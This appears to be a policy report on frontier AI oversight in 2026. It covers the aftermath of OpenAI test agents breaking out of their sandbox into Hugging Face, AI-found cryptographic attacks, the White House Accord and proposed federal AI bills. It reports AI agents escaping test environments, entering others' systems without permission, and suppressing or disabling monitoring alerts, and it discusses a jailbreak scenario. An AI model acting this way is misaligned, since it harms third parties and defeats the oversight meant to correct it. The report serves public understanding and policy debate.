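Even a thorough review of Sol as a product might have reassured reviewers. When OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in some cases fell more than a hundredfold. The danger came from how OpenAI ran its models internally, which a release review does not examine. The August framework also reportedly has no process for public incident reports.

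California's frontier AI law requires developers to report some incidents, but it did not apply to the break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. Any report would have gone to the state's emergency office, not to the public. The EU's AI Act probably did not cover the model either, because the Act's main duties apply to models on the European market and OpenAI had kept this research model to itself.

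The public therefore learned of the break-in because two companies chose to disclose it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents went unreported.

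### Letters from Congress and a federal inquiry

The first known request from Congress is dated 31 July. In it, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing and asked why it had not spotted the activity sooner (House Homeland Security Committee's *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026)).

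On 10 August the Texas Democrat Greg Casar led 28 members of Congress in a broader demand that OpenAI publish its logs and answer questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied but did not release the logs, and on 2 September Casar called the response "insufficient". His office also sent a follow-up letter pointing out that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the evaluations had continued both times.

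In August, a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection and privacy statutes (quoted in City & State Pennsylvania, 2026).

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 9 September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called its decision to continue testing "reckless". Hawley said OpenAI knew at the time that its agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the outside investigators did not determine when the company found out. OpenAI's own report partly supports Hawley's claim, because one team saw the activity in May. But the report does not show that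 the people who restarted the tests in July understood the danger.

The same week, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess its models (Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). His letter, like the others, was a request. Congress can compel answers with a subpoena, but these members had not used one.

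The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, as Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

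The FTC is relying on its usual power over unfair and deceptive business practices. A source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* said the agency took its first steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, so the break-in cannot have been the only reason for the inquiry. The inquiry fits Trump's position that existing law enforcement can "rein things in" without new AI rules.

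### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, a month after serving it with a subpoena. Because the state's frontier AI law did not cover the incident, he relied on older, more general laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out two claims.

One claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

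The deception claim looks easier to prove. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight. If it did, its August report counts against it, because the company admits there that its best monitoring was not running. The nuisance claim depends more on potential harm, since the known damage was limited. Bonta also argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

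Bonta called the break-in one of 80 known incidents. That figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these were confirmed cyberattacks, but the complaint describes others besides the break-in, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, although a court could count violations differently. An injunction would matter more. The suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). California also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

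OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta partly support this, but it is a weak legal defence. The reply does point to a problem with relying on lawsuits, since OpenAI supplied much of the evidence against itself and a developer that had said nothing would have been harder to sue. No court had ruled on the claims by early December.

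### The Accord and its deadlines

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, and Trump ordered the executive branch that day to use the new term.

The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control. On 3 December the White House announced dates for them after a meeting with the signatories, according to CNA (2026). OpenAI had already reported some measures of each kind after the break-in:

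| Layer | Date set on 3 December | OpenAI's earlier measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models during training and use | Announce a process by 31 December; minimum standards in place by 31 January | Stronger isolation of tests; monitoring of models' reasoning |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | Form it by 31 December | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run |
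| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December | One-off reviews by CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research |
| An independent committee of the board | Aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance | Oversight of the incident review by its Safety and Security Committee |

On paper, the Accord covers training, which the June executive order does not. It also addresses the kind of break-in that happened at Hugging Face. Its controls should prevent models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways, according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

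Nothing in the White House Accord is enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it sets no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The companies promised to meet regularly to write standards, and the text says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

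On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton; the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson; the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around 1 February 2027. Ferguson's position is odd because he helps lead a body meant to keep America ahead in AI while his agency investigates two of the Accord's signatories.

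The Force has since gone further than the Accord. It told Axios that reporting and fixing security incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The report also describes an Anthropic test model that submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website; the department processed none of them. The report specifies no way of monitoring the new duty and no penalty for ignoring it. Without a law behind it, the Force's statement is closer to the White House's June request to OpenAI than to a reporting rule.

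### OpenAI's pauses compared with the pledges

OpenAI's measures were more specific than the Accord. By late August, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it required monitoring of the models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve software tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

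OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release while it strengthened its own research systems and tested them with attacks. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI said the work had taken significant money and time. In late September it delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns, the Associated Press reported.

The Accord has nothing comparable. Companies that sign it agree to find and fix problems, but it doesn't specify when they should pause training or testing while they do so. A signatory could hire an auditor, receive an alarming report and continue a training run without breaking its commitments, as long as it was working on the problem.

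OpenAI's changes did not fix every problem. In early October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Bonta's complaint as described in the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A written policy that requires monitoring does little if agents can disable the monitors, so an outside auditor would have to test whether the monitors withstand attempts to suppress or disable them.

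### Can companies police themselves?

Some of this work can only happen inside the company. An official in Washington could not have read 70,000 messages as agents sent them, or stopped a test within half an hour. OpenAI also had new rules five weeks after disclosing its role, while Congress was still sending letters.

The Accord may also ease competitive pressure, because a company that slows down to improve its controls has less to lose if its rivals have promised similar work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a "significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to audits, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom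 companies need to innovate, including on safety.

The break-in is the best argument on the other side. Before July, OpenAI had a security team and a good monitoring system, much as the Accord's first two layers recommend, but it did not apply the monitoring to its most dangerous tests, and a warning from one team did not reach the people who needed it. Another internal team might have caught this, but it would have worked for the same managers and faced the same pressure to keep research moving. In the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned whether the leading laboratories' intentions match the public interest.

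Earlier pledges have a mixed record. Many of the same companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written after the 2024 election, describes more progress on security testing than on public reporting about what models could do. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises under Trump, only some explicitly said yes. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, more recently found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. All four, or their parent companies, signed the Accord.

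Some signatories do not think self-policing is enough either. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that the country needs "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", including independent assessments and incident reporting (Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*). OpenAI's motives may be partly self-interested, since a large developer may prefer one federal rule to many state ones. Still, it is hard to defend voluntary controls as sufficient when a company that runs them is asking for binding ones.

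The pledges could gain some legal force indirectly. A company that publicly promises an independent audit and then obstructs it might face a deception claim from the FTC or a state, on much the same theory as California's lawsuit. That risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

### What evidence could exist by early 2027

By 31 December each company should be able to name its auditor and describe the process for its controls. Outsiders could easily check both, but they would learn only that the company had made the arrangements.

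The board committees' first compliance reviews will probably deal mostly with plans, because there is little time for anything more. The target date for the reviews is 31 January, the same day the minimum standards are due. A committee that meets in mid-January may have no finished standards to apply, and an auditor hired at the end of December will have had a few weeks at most. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full independent investigation of agents' misbehaviour could take weeks or months.

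A short audit could still produce useful evidence if it were narrow. An auditor could stage a harmless escape attempt and time how long staff took to stop it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would make the result simple to score. Each company could publish how many incidents it has had since July and when it detected and disclosed each one. An audit report would be more credible if it stated, as Wijk and colleagues did in August, who paid for it, what the auditor was allowed to see and what the company removed.

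The published parts of the Accord do not require the companies to release any of this, and the White House has not said it will publish what it receives. The FTC's subpoenas and California's lawsuit can force companies to hand over documents, but subpoenaed material may stay confidential and a court case could take years.

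## Attacks on cryptography found by AI

In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. These discoveries are harder to restrict than a model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it hosted the model, but a mathematical attack may fit in a short paper or program, and anyone who gets a copy can use it without the model that found it. Other researchers can also learn where to look just from hearing that an attack exists.

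Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met exchange information privately over the internet. Digital signatures let a computer check that a website, message or software update comes from its stated source and that nobody has altered it. Many current systems would fail against a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, so NIST has been choosing "post-quantum" replacements and finalised the first three in 2024.

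### HAWK

HAWK, a candidate for an additional post-quantum signature standard, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when an Anthropic researcher set Mythos Preview to work on it. The model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing to find, develop and check an attack, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped with project management.

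The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the estimated work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but users would have needed keys twice as long to get the security its designers had promised.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of the paper to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the paper with demonstration code, and the news went to NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* explains that the possible repairs would have made HAWK too large or too slow to compete. Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but anyone could read and run the attack the model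 had found.

The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could also check the result just by running the code and seeing whether it recovered keys. Anthropic published a second attack that day, on a weakened research version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Two Anthropic researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident that the second attack was correct.

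Neither attack required anyone to change software. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use, and suggested that academics, governments and industry would have to work out the answer together. They had not agreed on one when the companies found weaknesses in cryptography that people were using.

### The November papers

Anthropic was more cautious with four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. It shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing the papers on 30 November. One described a theoretical quantum attack that beat known methods only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses.

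That weekend 21 cryptographers, including Green and Stanford's Dan Boneh, launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such results and advise on how to disclose them. The group found that the attack fell far short of compromising the standards and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems.

By then rumours had spread that an AI company had broken the encryption protecting the internet. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a scrambled version of one paper's title, and somebody unscrambled it the next morning, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. An Anthropic engineer had also posted a link to CIRG's new website. That post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, and some readers took it as a hint of a major break, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers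 launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) blames the commentators and praises CIRG for its measured advice. One critic quoted by thezvi blames Anthropic and the people it briefed, saying their weeks of secrecy "caused unnecessary panic". The critic has a point, since the attacks in the papers did not threaten any cryptography in use, but Anthropic could not be sure of that until other experts had checked its work.

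CIRG also has little institutional structure so far. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) noted that CIRG's website did not explain how the group would choose cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

### Weaknesses in systems already in use

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the US Office of the National Cyber Director jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The announcement did not name the companies or the systems. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.

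Between the two statements, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the request was weeks old by then and came before the rumours. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP's inquiry.

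*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the government's dealings with AI companies to a "secret regulatory regime". According to the text of this Axios article posted on the forum LessWrong by interstice (2026), the private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had agreed to pause.

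In their joint statement, the companies did not mention the request or announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

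The companies added that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's report *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) said this appeared to confirm that their tests were continuing. That is a reasonable reading, but the statement would also fit a smaller programme of the kind the NSA reportedly wanted.

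No known law required the companies to agree, just as none did with the White House's June request over GPT-5.6. A government order not to publish an attack would probably face the same free-speech objection as the encryption rules of the 1990s. But the companies had their own reasons to keep the methods secret, because their systems rely on the same cryptography as everyone else's.

The interstice post also highlights the article's claim that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If this is true, the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 has worked more like licensing than the order's text suggests.

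### Why the HAWK procedure did not carry over

NIST runs its competition in public so that people will attack the candidates before anyone relies on them. Anthropic therefore knew whom to tell about the attack on HAWK, other cryptographers had a place to discuss it, and the designers could resolve the problem by withdrawing their candidate.

Cryptography already in use has thousands of suppliers and no comparable place to report an attack. NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, but it has said little. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST's 3 December statement named no algorithms and seemed to address only Anthropic's published papers. The NSA gave more technical guidance, but it also breaks codes, and many cryptographers distrust the agency. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. There is no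 public evidence that it did, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

The US government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal security flaws that its agencies find. Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. In this case the companies found the weaknesses, so the government was not the only party deciding what to reveal.

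The other big difference is that nobody had to replace HAWK, whereas systems in use will take years to upgrade. An executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Some companies have shortened their timetables because of the new findings. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their upgrades in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

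The NCSC says about 70% of Britain's internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, so the country is further along than these dates might suggest. But Soghoian warns that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline.

The slow upgrade is a good reason to keep the methods secret. If the companies published them now, attackers could use them long before most organisations had replaced the affected systems. The slow upgrade is a weaker reason for refusing to say which systems are affected, because organisations need to know what to replace first.

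The authorities' advice has also revealed part of the secret. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods that it had never approved for them, without saying that any were weak. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography. Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they were moving away from one such system. Valsorda's inference may be wrong, but attackers can read his analysis as easily as defenders can. A hospital or small company without a cryptographer is less likely to have seen it and still has no official answer.

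### How urgent the threat is

The agencies assessed, in consultation with the companies, that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Officials repeated this assessment on 3 December when they met the companies that had signed the White House Accord, The Standard reported. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

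Outsiders cannot check these statements, and the American wording does not rule out an immediate but narrow threat. However, the companies gave themselves months for their hurried upgrades, which suggests they did not expect attacks within days.

Even a distant threat to encryption matters now for data that needs to stay secret for decades, such as health records or diplomatic messages. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies collect encrypted data that they cannot yet read and store it until they can. Upgrading encryption protects future messages but not copies already taken.

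### Should the research slow down?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*). She considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use. But she argues that slowing legitimate research would mainly hold back defenders, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

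The autumn's events support her view on containment, because OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses independently and Google also reported progress. But all three are American companies with some of the strongest models. A rival with weaker models might need months longer, which would give defenders valuable time to upgrade.

The best argument for a pause is that spies cannot steal an attack nobody has worked out. The companies' security record is mixed, as the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in showed. Defenders can also start replacing a system once they have evidence of a serious weakness, without waiting for a finished attack.

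A pause on all cryptography research would do more harm, because it would also stop companies from testing the replacements. Anthropic's November papers lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice behind two of the new standards and raised its confidence in another type. Organisations about to spend heavily on new systems need that kind of information. Green wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was still moving to new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026).

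These arguments support restricting only the work of turning known weaknesses in deployed systems into working attacks. The small team that the NSA reportedly proposed might serve that purpose, but nobody has published its terms. If the team handled all the research, academic cryptographers would have much less chance to check the results.

In an article described in Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, urged AI companies to give academics access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. CIRG has since asked the companies to share which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent attacking each one. This information would help organisations replace vulnerable systems without revealing how to break them, although people would soon notice if a widely used system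 was missing from the list and might suspect it had been broken.

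## Bills and state laws that would set standing rules

Congress has not passed a law written for frontier models, which is one reason federal officials relied on private requests and export rules in 2026. In the United States, only states have passed such laws. Several bills in Congress would add federal rules, and most would also override part of the state legislation.

### California and New York

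California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was in force throughout the disputes over Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state has since amended it to follow California's law closely.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same |
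| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The state's emergency office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
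| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The main requirement in both laws is a safety framework, in which a developer explains how it looks for catastrophic risks, limits them, and decides whether to release a model. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

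Neither law lets a regulator stop a release. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. A developer could therefore write a framework with weak limits, follow it and lawfully release a dangerous model. The states can still penalize a company that breaks its own published rules or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the federal proposals of June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

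### Four federal proposals compared

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the main frontier AI bill before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft they published on 4 June. Also on 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own bill privately until Politico reported on it on 16 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

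| | Models covered | Who tests | Who can block a model, and on what proof | Review | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Outside auditors; the largest developers need one licensed by Commerce | The commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing at Commerce; a court only after a final order | Bars new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
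| June draft | Frontier models, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Nobody | None needed | Bars laws aimed at model development for three years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that took over $100 million of computing, from companies earning $500 million a year from them | No outside testers | The homeland security secretary, after a listed incident has happened | Reconsideration within days, then a federal appeals court | Leaves state AI laws in place |
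| Anthropic's bill | Very large models from the biggest developers | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce shows an imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | The judge rules before the model stops | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

### Inside the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's duties increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report when releasing it and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and taken in more than $50 million, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that the developer follows it. The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must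 retain a licensed "independent verification organization" that judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those models. The bill also doesn't directly require a company to make the fixes its auditor recommends, although Commerce could write rules that do.

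The bill's incident-reporting rules are broader than California's. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident do not require harm. One is loss of control of a model, which the commentary takes to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within three days of learning what its agents had done. But the public might not have heard about it from the government, because the reports would be confidential and Commerce would publish only anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2028.

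The emergency power lets the commerce secretary issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on new findings. Every order must state the conditions for ending it. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can lead to prison.

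The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some of the improvised restrictions of 2026, but whether the clause applies depends on the reason an official gives. The June letter to Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence rather than catastrophic risk. A future commerce secretary could give the same reason and argue that the export rules still apply.

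### What the other proposals add

The June draft included no power to halt a model, but it went further than the FRONTIER Act in other ways. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for CAISI, about ten times its current allocation, and grants for maintainers of critical open-source software. The draft would also have required large developers to give those maintainers access to their models for security work. None of the other three bills gives anyone outside government and auditing firms a right to use a restricted model.

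The AI Kill Switch Act would make large developers keep a working means of slowing, suspending or shutting down their systems. The government could order them to use it only after a "covered incident", in which a system resists shutdown, hides from monitoring, escapes control, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing do not count. A new company's first model would probably not be covered at first, because coverage depends on the previous year's revenue.

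Anthropic's bill uses nearly the same damage figures as the FRONTIER Act but lists fewer causes. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Under the policy framework behind the bill, the rules would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An evaluator who finds an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to go to court.

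In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly in its emergency power and in how little rulemaking it allows. He thought its terms for auditors' access to information were better.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in November, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside tests for frontier laboratories, evaluators who work inside them, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The essay is not a bill, so it contains no statutory standard of proof or appeal procedure. It differs from the other measures mainly in that it would let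 the government step in before a model is finished.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further still. Their September bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. To enforce the ban, officials would have to show that a system has a forbidden trait, but not that it is about to hurt anyone. The ban's scope therefore depends on the bill's definitions, which the magazine *Reason* argued in November would make some existing AI illegal. That month Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

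### One jailbreak, several laws

Suppose an American company with $10 billion a year in revenue releases a hosted model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Three days later, an outside researcher reports a jailbreak that gets the model to write working exploit code for a known flaw. Available rival models can write the same code, and nobody has been hurt. This scenario is close to Anthropic's account of what happened with Fable 5.

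Under the California and New York laws, the company would have published a safety report at release. The jailbreak would probably not count as a reportable incident, and neither state could order the company to do anything about it. The June draft would add a licensed auditor who could criticise the safeguards, but the model would stay online.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to determine that the jailbreak created an impending risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which is hard to do on the basis of one known flaw. The company would point to its rivals' models, as Anthropic did in June, but that defence might work only partly. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", but its separate exemption for public information doesn't cover information available only from other AI models. Lawyers could argue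 about whether help from a rival's chatbot counts as publicly available.

If the secretary acted anyway, the company would know the reasons and the conditions for getting its model back. It could demand a hearing at which Commerce would have to show adequate evidence. But courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order during its 45 days. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so an order of the same length would end before a judge could rule on whether the facts justified it.

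The AI Kill Switch Act would not authorise an order in the Fable 5 episode, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses that episode, in which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". Homeland Security might argue that a jailbroken model is pursuing a goal its developer never intended, which is part of the bill's definition of losing control. But the definition excludes structured tests, and the researcher found the jailbreak by testing the model.

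Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to stop the model, and the judge would very likely refuse on this evidence. Amodei's outline might have helped earlier, if the evaluators inside the company had found the jailbreak before release. Under the Sanders-Casar ban, the jailbreak would be irrelevant, because the question would be whether anyone could lawfully have built the model.

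If the jailbreak were universal and let people with no training attack hospital networks and power stations, the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act the same day. Commerce could restrict only particular groups of users, so that vetted defenders could keep using the model, or impose restrictions that apply only until a certain safeguard is in place. Under Anthropic's bill, Commerce would first need a judge's approval. Courts can issue emergency orders within hours, but officials would have to bring evidence they could defend. The homeland security secretary would still have to wait for an incident, by which time the damage might be done.

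### What happens to state law

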